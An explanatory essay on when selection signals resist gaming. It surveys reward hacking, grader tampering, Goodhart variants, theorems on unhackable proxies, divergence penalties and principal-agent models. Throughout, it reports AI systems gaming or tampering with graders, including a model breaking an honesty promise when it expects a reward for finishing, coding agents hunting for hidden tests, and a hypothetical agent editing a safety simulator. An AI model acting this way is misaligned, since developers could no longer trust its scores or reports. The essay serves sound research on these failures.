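# When selection signals resist gaming by the system being selected

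## What it means to game a selection signal

A selection signal is a score or outcome that determines which candidates survive. The candidates can be organisms, job applicants, computer programs or the behaviors of a machine-learning model. The signal is usually a proxy for what whoever set up the selection wants, and a candidate can sometimes game it by scoring well without providing that. Some signals are much easier to game than others.

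Developers can train a language model to write code by giving it problems and running each program it writes through a set of tests, which compare the program's results on a few inputs with the right answers. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses this set-up with the harder problems from a collection of programming-contest tasks, at most ten tests per problem, and 500 training steps with a batch of 64 at each step. After every step, the training procedure makes the model more likely to write programs like the ones that scored well. Trying actions and strengthening those that score well is called reinforcement learning. It changes the model's policy, the rule that determines how the model acts in each situation (here, which program it writes for each problem).

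The developers' true objective is to have programs that work on every valid input, but they cannot measure this because there are too many inputs to try. They instead use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the objective, which in this case is success on the tests. The grader is whatever computes the signal. Here it is the test suite, but elsewhere it may be a human judge, a horse breeder or a reward model, which is a second model that predicts what people would approve of. Gaming means scoring higher on the proxy in ways that do not advance the true objective or that set it back. When the proxy is a training reward, researchers usually call this reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter and so might push things under the table.

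A coding model that has seen the ten tests can game them by writing a program that stores the ten answers. The program gets full marks but fails on other inputs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the general situation as compression, in which the grader maps many different behaviours onto one score and training then drifts towards whichever of them is easiest to produce. If that is right, gaming should be most common where honest work is hardest. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found roughly this in current frontier models, whose attempts to obtain an answer instead of deriving it were concentrated on the hardest problems.

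### Exploiting a grader and tampering with it

Automated systems gamed test suites before language models wrote much code. GenProg, a tool for repairing software, makes variants of a broken program, counts how many tests each variant passes, and gives the better ones more offspring. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers used GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with target files on disk. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once. One variant had deleted the target files, which caused the test function to give it and all its peers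 full marks.

Returning an empty list exploited a grader that worked as its designers had built it. Deleting the files was tampering, which is gaming that changes the grader or what the grader observes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the same distinction and adds that a better reward model can in principle fix the exploitation of a faulty one, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the reward model. In GenProg's case, a test that the output contains the same numbers as the input would rule out the empty list, but no extra test helps while a candidate can delete the answers.

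A system can tamper with a selection signal by corrupting the information the grader receives, without changing the grader itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes influence on the reward function from influence on the information that reaches it. In a toy example from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent that is supposed to water tomatoes can step onto a square that alters its observations so that every tomato looks watered. Because the reward depends on those observations, the agent can get the maximum reward by standing on the square, without watering any tomatoes.

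Researchers disagree on how to classify such cases. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes the tomato example as reward gaming. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) explains the disagreement using the example of a system that fakes the appearance of a diamond in a vault. The system exploited a bad specification if the developers wrote down a reward for the appearance of a diamond, but it tampered with the inputs if they wrote down a reward for an actual diamond. Since the act is the same either way, it seems cleaner to ask what the system changed. A system that games the signal through the answers it submits is exploiting it, however silly the answers, while one that changes the grader, its files or its sensors is tampering. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) sorts the behaviour of AI agents in much this way. It counts editing a verifier as tampering, and producing a nearly empty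 file that satisfies a shallow format check as proxy gaming. It has a separate category for agents that crash or stall the grader to avoid a bad mark.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law is the general observation that measures become less reliable under pressure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it. The paper builds on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates them with height and basketball. The first mechanism is noise. A score is partly luck, so the candidates with the highest scores are on average worse than their scores suggest, just as a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player at 6′3″. The second is extreme values. A relationship that holds in the ordinary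 range can break far outside it. For example, the tallest man on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. The third is mistaken cause. If two things are only correlated, increasing one may not change the other, so practising basketball will not make anybody taller. The fourth is an adversary, somebody with different aims who learns what the measure is and arranges to score well on it, as when a hopeful player lies about his height.

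In the noise case, suppose true quality and error are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances *g* and *e*. A candidate with score *M* then has an expected quality of *M* × *g*/(*g* + *e*), which is half the score if the variances are equal. Picking the top scorer is still the best available choice, because expected quality rises with *M*. The top score tends to overstate quality even though nobody has gamed it. Extreme values and mistaken causes can also do real damage without an opponent. Only the adversarial case involves another party who responds to the choice of measure, and this is what most people mean by gaming.

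### Foresight and blind search

A system can game a measure without understanding it, as GenProg did. It copied programs, varied them and kept the variants that scored well, and deleting the target files happened to score well.

Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment with digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs that compete for computer time. Charles Ofria was studying how they cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication in the meantime. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to climb, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria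 switched to random inputs that matched the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that speed up replication only some of the time, and one that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

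The organisms that happened to go quiet during the test left descendants. They didn't need to know they were being tested, though an observer who saw only their behaviour might well call it deception.

A system can also game a signal by anticipating what its grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They point out that a model can consistently collect high reward without representing its grader, and that a reward-seeker looks just like a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that made opposite claims about the grader's preferences. They then gave both copies the same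 task, so any difference in behaviour must come from the difference in belief.

They applied the method to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and finishing the job. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so nearly all the change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. Still, the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over the run. Reinforcement that at first only keeps whatever behavior scores well can apparently produce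 a system that anticipates how it will be scored.

Blind search can strengthen a trick only after the trick has turned up among the attempts that the grader scores, so making the trick very rare may be enough to prevent gaming. A system with foresight, however, can use a trick it has never been rewarded for. Hiding the grader's rules hampers a system that reasons about them but has no direct effect on blind search, which doesn't read them.

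Behaviour alone often doesn't show which kind of gaming is happening. Gui built a coding environment in which the answer could not leak, and nearly every model tested still searched for it. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the stored objects underneath that history, then the whole filesystem for a newer copy of the source or for hidden tests. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak. That may be right, but a model working out for itself where the answers might be would look in the same places. Everitt and colleagues remark that "competence often precedes comprehension" and leave open how much causal reasoning tampering requires.

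### Four candidate conditions

If gaming can come from either source, a signal that resists it has to withstand both. Four conditions are candidates for what makes the difference:

1. The measurement is complete and costly to fake. The signal responds to everything in the true objective, and a high score is harder to counterfeit than to earn.
2. Selection acts at the right level. The level of selection is the unit whose success the signal scores, such as a gene, an individual, a group or a whole team of agents. A member that gains only when its group gains has less use for a shortcut at the group's expense.
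3. The evaluated system has no hand in the scoring. The opposite arrangement, in which it helps to produce its own score, is self-scoring.
4. The grader is out of the system's reach.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the demand for completeness a strict mathematical form. It defines a proxy as unhackable if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward.

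Even a fairly indirect role in the scoring can cause trouble. Dharna and colleagues describe a training method called PAIRED, in which one program sets tasks for two learners and is rewarded according to the gap between their scores, in order to find tasks that are hard but possible. One of the learners also benefits from a wide gap. When researchers tried the method on simulated robot control, the task-setting program seemed to tell the learners apart, applying noticeably stronger forces to the one whose failure widened the gap and making the task easier for the other. The researchers never fully worked out how it identified them.

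"Out of reach" covers three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the system can alter the grader. If it cannot, the grader is protected. Protection would have stopped GenProg from deleting its target files, but the empty list would still have passed the test.

A grader is hidden if the system cannot read its rules. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts a coding agent's edits to the tests as hacking but treats read-only inspection as permissible. Inspection may still be enough to let a system game the grader. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, a model left a grading file in its workspace unchanged but added irrelevant string-handling code to its program because the file checked for it.

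Scores can reveal a test's rules even when the system being selected cannot see them. Ofria's organisms could neither edit his test nor inspect its code, but information about the test reached them through which ones survived each generation. The coding set-up with 500 steps and batches of 64 produces at least 32,000 scored attempts, each carrying a little information about what the grader accepts. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests that keeping a proxy secret may work against adversaries of ordinary intelligence, such as employees who do not know which metrics their employer uses, but probably not against a superintelligent one. Ofria's case shows that secrecy can also fail against organisms with no intelligence, given enough rounds of selection.

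### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theorem is certain, but only under its assumptions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether over-optimising a measure is merely useless or harmful depends on how often very large errors occur, which still has to be found out for any given system. The causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues can rule out an incentive to tamper but can never establish one. Economic models show that a mechanism is internally consistent and in which direction each factor changes the outcome, but not that real people or programs fit the model. Field observation establishes that something happens but is weaker evidence of why, and collections of striking cases, like the 26 anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way*, don't show how often it happens. Training experiments can vary one condition while holding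 the others fixed, so they provide the best evidence of cause, but their results are established only for the systems trained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warned that its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and that its results might not hold for models that could.

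## Theorems on when a proxy is safe to optimise

Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, whether a proxy is unhackable depends on which policies are available. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Each reward function ranks policies by return, the total reward a policy collects on average. Ties do not count as disagreement, so an unhackable proxy may give two policies the same score even when one is better under the true reward.

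Two kinds of proxy pass this test but are uninteresting. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same return, so it never reverses a ranking but can't be used to select a policy. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and anyone who could write one down would hardly need a proxy. The important question is whether any proxy between these two extremes also passes.

A proxy that leaves out some of what matters can be safe or unsafe to optimise. Suppose a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. If the robot only picks a set of rooms to clean, a proxy that counts just the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It prefers one set to another only if that set has at least one more counted room, and the uncounted kitchen can at most cancel out that lead. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable,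 since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

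### Random policies and the first theorem

The robot's proxy is safe only because the robot picks its rooms outright. Consider three policies, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a fourth that chooses between *a* and *c* at random:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1 |
| *b* | 2 | 1 |
| *c* | 3 | 2 |
| *a* with probability 0.75, *c* with probability 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The proxy does not reverse the order of any pair among *a*, *b* and *c*, though it fails to distinguish *a* from *b*. But the mixture of *a* and *c* beats *b* on the proxy and loses to it on the true objective, so the proxy is hackable once random mixtures are allowed. The same holds for any mixture of *a* and *c* that picks *c* with a probability between zero and one half.

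The general argument works the same way. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best by both and some policy is worst by both (here *c* and *a*). Every other policy has the same true reward as some mixture of these two, and the same proxy reward as some mixture of them, possibly a different one. For *b*, the mixture contains 50% *c* on the true reward and 0% on the proxy. Whenever the two percentages differ, the mixture halfway between them (25% *c* here) forms a reversed pair with the policy. The rewards are therefore unhackable only if the percentages agree for every policy, and then both rewards rank all policies alike.

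Mixing of this kind needs a policy that remembers the result of its coin toss. In a hallway, for example, picking a direction at random and keeping to it is different from picking a new direction at every step. Much of reinforcement learning uses stationary policies, which choose each action from the current state alone. The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers these policies too. It states that two non-trivial unhackable rewards must be equivalent on any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, a set is open if the action probabilities of any policy in it can be changed slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set.

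The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore has one direction of steepest improvement in the space of these frequencies. Unless the proxy and the true reward share that direction, some small step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and in an open set a small enough step in any direction stays inside the set.

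The set of all stationary policies contains an open set, as do the set of policies whose proxy return is within any fixed distance of the best and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Considering only policies that score well, or only those that hardly randomise, therefore does not avoid the problem. The theorem may not strictly apply to a neural network, which usually has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are situations to respond to and so cannot vary its behaviour in every direction. The local argument still applies. If, at any setting of the parameters, the change that raises the proxy fastest differs from the change that raises the true reward fastest, then some small adjustment improves one and worsens the other.

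### Finite sets and a correction

Finite sets of policies are less restrictive. The second theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that, on any such set, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. Before the first reversal, the pair involved must tie, and the reward at that point is the required proxy. The theorem covers the set of all deterministic policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions, which is why the cleaning robot could have a safe and incomplete proxy.

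*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the theorem also requires that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, a non-trivial proxy must rank one above the other, so it either agrees with the true reward completely or reverses it. The paper treats the omission as minor, which seems right, since adding a third policy off the line repairs it. The policies *a*, *b* and *c* meet the corrected condition.

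The same paper applies the definition to world models, the simulations in which a system plans or trains. Even when the reward is correct, a simulation that predicts the consequences of actions imperfectly can rank two policies in the wrong order. As with proxy rewards, on sets of policies that contain an open set, two non-trivial simulations either rank all policies alike or reverse some pair. On finite sets, however, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy are not enough to guarantee a safe but imperfect simulation. As a partial remedy, the paper loosens the definition by a tolerance ε and derives a planning horizon within which exploitation in this looser sense cannot occur.

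### Staying close to known behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy that works for the behaviour they have in mind, rather than one that ranks every conceivable policy. Checking that numbers come out in order is a reasonable test of the sorting programs people usually write, but not of GenProg's, which returned an empty list. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds a weaker definition on this observation. It fixes a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning, and requires only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation *r* over the situations and actions that policy produces. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's.

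One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true objective is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated under ordinary driving. A policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic moved freely while the cars waiting to join it stood still. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the correlation under human driving provides very little evidence about that behaviour.

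Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward that a new policy gains over the base policy. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, it is:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. Each visit the new policy makes has a ratio, which is how often the new policy visits that state and action divided by how often the base policy does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus one, so it is zero if the policies behave alike.

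In these units, the proxy is *r* times the true reward plus an error with standard deviation √(1 − *r*²). Under the base policy, the error averages zero. A new policy can raise that average by reaching situations with large errors more often, but only to at most the error's standard deviation times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward term. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the new policy gains one standard deviation on the proxy. If χ² is 1.25, it gains at least 0.41 standard deviations of true reward. If χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out harm. If the new policy reaches situations the base policy never reaches, there is no bound.

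This suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty for leaving the base policy. Developers of language models already use such a penalty, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' choices of action. Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing how often the policies visit each situation instead, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions but led to blood glucose far outside the healthy range. They also propose replacing KL with χ² divergence, which penalises rare behaviour much more heavily.

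They tested the idea in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
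| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

For a language model that gives a single response, comparing visits and comparing actions are equivalent, so only the choice between KL and χ² matters in that row. Optimising the proxy without a penalty was worse than the base policy every time. The χ² penalty on visits beat the base policy every time, sometimes by a lot. But Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a developer with only a proxy cannot do. The "true" reward for the language model was also only a larger reward model, which they found could be hacked with enough optimisation.

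Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but train against the worst case. Many different true rewards are compatible with a given proxy and a given correlation. Their method looks for the policy that does best under whichever of these would be worst for it. The worst case has an exact solution, which gives a sharper bound in the same units:

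true gain ≥ *r* × proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the example with *r* = 0.8 and χ² = 1.25, this bound guarantees 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 under the earlier bound. It is tighter because it doesn't penalise the part of the move away from the base policy that the proxy gain accounts for.

In the same five environments, the resulting policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on the true reward. A variant that assumed the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features did best when that assumption held, but did worse when Liu and colleagues evaluated it on features it had not seen in training. Both methods train a second network to estimate how unusual each visit is. Part of the gain came from training that network more thoroughly, which also made the older method more robust.

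The correlation does not constrain behaviour that the base policy never shows, so the worst case there is unlimited. Liu and colleagues left trajectories with such behaviour out of their worst-case scores and reported separately how often they occurred. This keeps the scores finite but excludes the cases in which a proxy is least trustworthy.

### How often large errors occur

El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that the damage depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a similar result for training with a KL penalty. It writes the proxy score as the true value plus an error, and shows that whether the penalty limits the error depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. The paper calls an error heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

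Suppose the chance of an error above *x* falls like 1/*x*³, so that an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. A policy that produces such errors one time in a thousand raises its average score by at least 1. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.013, because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. If the chance of an error above *x* falls like e^(−*x*) instead, the same change gives a divergence of about 1. With heavy tails, the divergence needed for the same gain shrinks towards zero as the errors become larger and rarer. Policies can therefore have an arbitrarily high proxy score and almost no divergence from the base policy, yet no more true value than the base policy.

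Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² would be about 1,000 for the heavy-tailed policy in this example. If the error has finite variance, a policy cannot raise its average error without also raising χ². But Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty on visits has the same weakness as a KL penalty on actions.

They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. Independence is essential. In one of their examples, the error varies widely for candidates of ordinary quality and is zero for all others. A candidate with an extreme score is then almost certainly an ordinary one with a large positive error, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

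To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed, though one set of scores for random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that gamed the reward model by using the best one 1% of the time would have needed a divergence of about 13 and raised its average score by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence.

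*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had nevertheless found that true quality fell as optimisation of small reward models continued. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of quality, so whatever produces a large error also tends to make the text worse. They cannot rule out heavy tails that their search missed. Either way, light tails alone do not make a reward model safe. Capping the score prevents the heavy-tailed failure, and a test suite with a maximum mark already has a cap. But a capped score can still be gamed, as when GenProg's empty list got the maximum mark.

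### How much a proxy would have to specify

All these guarantees require the optimiser to stay near familiar behaviour, which also limits what it can achieve. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy would need without that restriction. In their model, the reward depends only on outcomes. The designer fixes the proxy, and then the agent learns its environment completely and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

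They count an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold *s*, set somewhere between the outcomes of two kinds of policy. The first has no information. An untrained network controlling a humanoid robot, for example, will probably make it fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second has full information about its environment but maximises a reward unrelated to what people want, so it could rearrange the world in ways that are far worse.

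Their main theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/*p*) × [*s* log₂(*s*/*u*) + (1 − *s*) log₂((1 − *s*)/(1 − *u*))]

Here *u* is the average true value of maximising the best unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. The bracket grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The probability *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. If each safe outcome is attainable only one time in a million, the proxy needs roughly a million of them, so that the agent can still reach one when the others are impossible.

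For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The bound depends heavily on these guesses. With *s* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.001, the bracket is only about 4 bits, so an attainability of one in a billion gives 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of human feedback, but not an absurd amount of data. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare.

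The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is a serious limitation because reward models are meant to generalise. Marklund and colleagues give a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the number of bits stays large because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This seems to depend on how broad the groups are, since a group as broad as "the power grid keeps running" would nearly always contain something attainable.

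Still, the model captures a real difficulty with patching proxies one failure at a time. In the paper's illustration, a utility company rewards a coding agent for keeping power outages rare and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could forbid both tricks once it had thought of them, but a sufficiently capable agent would have many others. An agent could not use any such trick if it were too incompetent to get its code accepted.

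The paper's other main result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. Their agent maximises a weighted proxy minus a KL penalty for leaving a set of harmless policies, and the weight is the optimisation pressure. However few bits the proxy contains, there is some proxy of that size and some level of pressure at which the agent does better than the best policy chosen without any information about true value, provided that some harmless policies are sometimes better than others. Under light pressure, the agent mostly shifts probability from some harmless policies to others. The first small gain in true value is proportional to the covariance of proxy and true value among those policies, so even a crude proxy helps if the covariance is positive. Under heavy pressure, the agent searches for whatever scores highest on the proxy, and the covariance among harmless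 policies does not indicate how good that will be. The theorem shows that a useful level of pressure exists but gives no way to find it.

### Whether training reaches the bad policies

The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues establishes only that a reversed pair of policies exists. It does not show whether training ever moves from the better policy to the worse one, or how much true value would be lost if it did, so it does not imply that gaming is inevitable. In the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, a training process that maximised the proxy would end at *c*, which is also the best policy on the true objective. Reversed pairs exist close to *c*, as the theorem requires, but they do little harm, because every mixture of the three policies with a proxy return within 0.1 of the maximum has a true return of at least 2.8 out of 3.

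Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition treats both directions of disagreement alike, so a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value counts against the proxy. Such policies are often irrelevant, since a robot learning to wash dishes will not discover a solution to climate change. They matter more if they are simple, because training may find them early, which makes the proxy look trustworthy, and then move on to a policy with a higher proxy score and a lower true value. In earlier experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

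Heavy-tailed policies are also just one of many kinds that score well on the proxy. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to raise the proxy score and the divergence together, which may let the true value rise too. But a better training method may find a policy that a weaker one never does. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that had been a standard test for years when improved optimisation produced a cartwheeling gait. It scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. The absence of gaming under weak optimisation is therefore only limited evidence that a proxy will resist gaming under strong optimisation.

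If training visits only a small part of the policy space, correcting the proxy there may be enough. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on a flawed proxy, collect preferences between its behaviour and a reference policy's, learn a correction to the proxy and repeat. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method mainly lowers the score of the worse behaviour, because proxies usually do harm by rewarding some behaviour too much. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat methods that learn a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer preferences. The preferences came from a simulated judge with access to the true reward, so the experiments do not show how well people would spot the bad behaviour.

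The theorems so far leave open when maximising a proxy does harm. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives conditions under which it does, using a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In this model, the state of the world has several features, resources are limited, and the proxy omits some features that matter. If an optimiser reaches the highest possible proxy score, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on it could have raised the score instead.

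Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had concluded that the true value eventually falls, given a technical condition called compactness. Neth objects that their result shows harm only if the lowest possible level of some omitted feature is low enough, which it might not be. Compactness also excludes any true value with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can plainly fail in that case too. Neth proposes two conditions instead:

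- **Minimal Balance:** every state with the highest true value has some omitted feature above its minimum. Full optimisation of the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every attainable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today. Full optimisation of the proxy then leaves things worse than they started.

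In Neth's example, the features are happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither can go below zero, and the true value is *x* + *y*. Resources limit the possible states to those with 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best attainable state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is worse than starting with both features at 3 (a total of 6), where Actual Balance holds, but slightly better than starting with both at 2 (a total of 4). The harm from optimising a proxy therefore depends on how good the starting state was.

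The outcome also depends on when the optimiser stops. Starting from 3 and 3, happiness can first rise to about 3.58 without lowering beauty, for a total of 6.58. Each further gain in happiness then lowers beauty by more than the last. The total is back to 6 when happiness reaches 4, and the final quarter point of happiness lowers beauty by two points. Neth suggests stopping as soon as the true value starts to fall, which requires knowing only whether it is rising or falling. That can be hard to tell when the omitted features cannot be measured or the damage is delayed. If an AI system is doing the optimising, it must also allow people to stop it.

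## Economic models of unmeasured effort, costly faking and secret scoring

An optimiser with limited resources diverts them from anything its proxy doesn't measure. Economists have long studied the same problem in employees and contractors, who choose how to spend their effort and usually care about more than the measure that sets their pay. Their models also cover two defences that the theorems leave out: making a high score hard to fake and keeping the scoring rule secret.

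### Effort on what the score misses

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers based on their pupils' test results. Supporters expected the bonus to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid this way to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure.

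In the model, an agent (the teacher) divides effort among several tasks, and a principal (the school) pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result. Suppose the school can measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. The best rate of pay for basic skills is then proportional to

*B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. The ratio *d* is the effort that the teacher withdraws from higher-order thinking for each extra unit spent on basic skills. If drilling displaces nothing, *d* is zero and the opponents' concern is unfounded. If drilling makes higher-order thinking easier to teach, *d* is negative and the school should pay more for test results than it would if *d* were zero. If *d* is large, the best rate can be negative, although the school values basic skills. Noise in the measure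 and the teacher's dislike of risk shrink the rate further.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use an extreme case to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. In their example, nobody can measure the contractor's courtesy and attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of this care. They also assume that time spent on speed is taken from care, and that the contractor will work a certain number of hours without a bonus. Any bonus for speed, however small, then leads the contractor to spend every hour on speed. With a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to divide the hours as the homeowner asks, so the best contract has no bonus. The fixed fee works only because the contractor would do some useful work anyway. A language model trained on human text may also do some useful work before reinforcement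 learning starts, but an untrained network would not.

When the tasks can go to different people, it is generally better in the model to give the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. Ownership can also help. McDonald's and Burger King franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned stores typically get no bonus on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that franchisees also own the long-term value of their store, so a strong incentive to sell today is less likely to make them neglect it. This pattern fits the model, but it could have other explanations.

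Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to AI systems. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation reduces them to a smaller number.
3. The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The system has limited effort to spend, such as computation.
5. Tools interact, so the number of qualities that matter grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

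They also assume that the system behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities. The effective weight of a measured quality combines its weight in the reward with its true value to the developers. The effective weight of an unmeasured quality includes only the part that comes from its true value. The distortion index of a quality is its effective weight divided by its true value.

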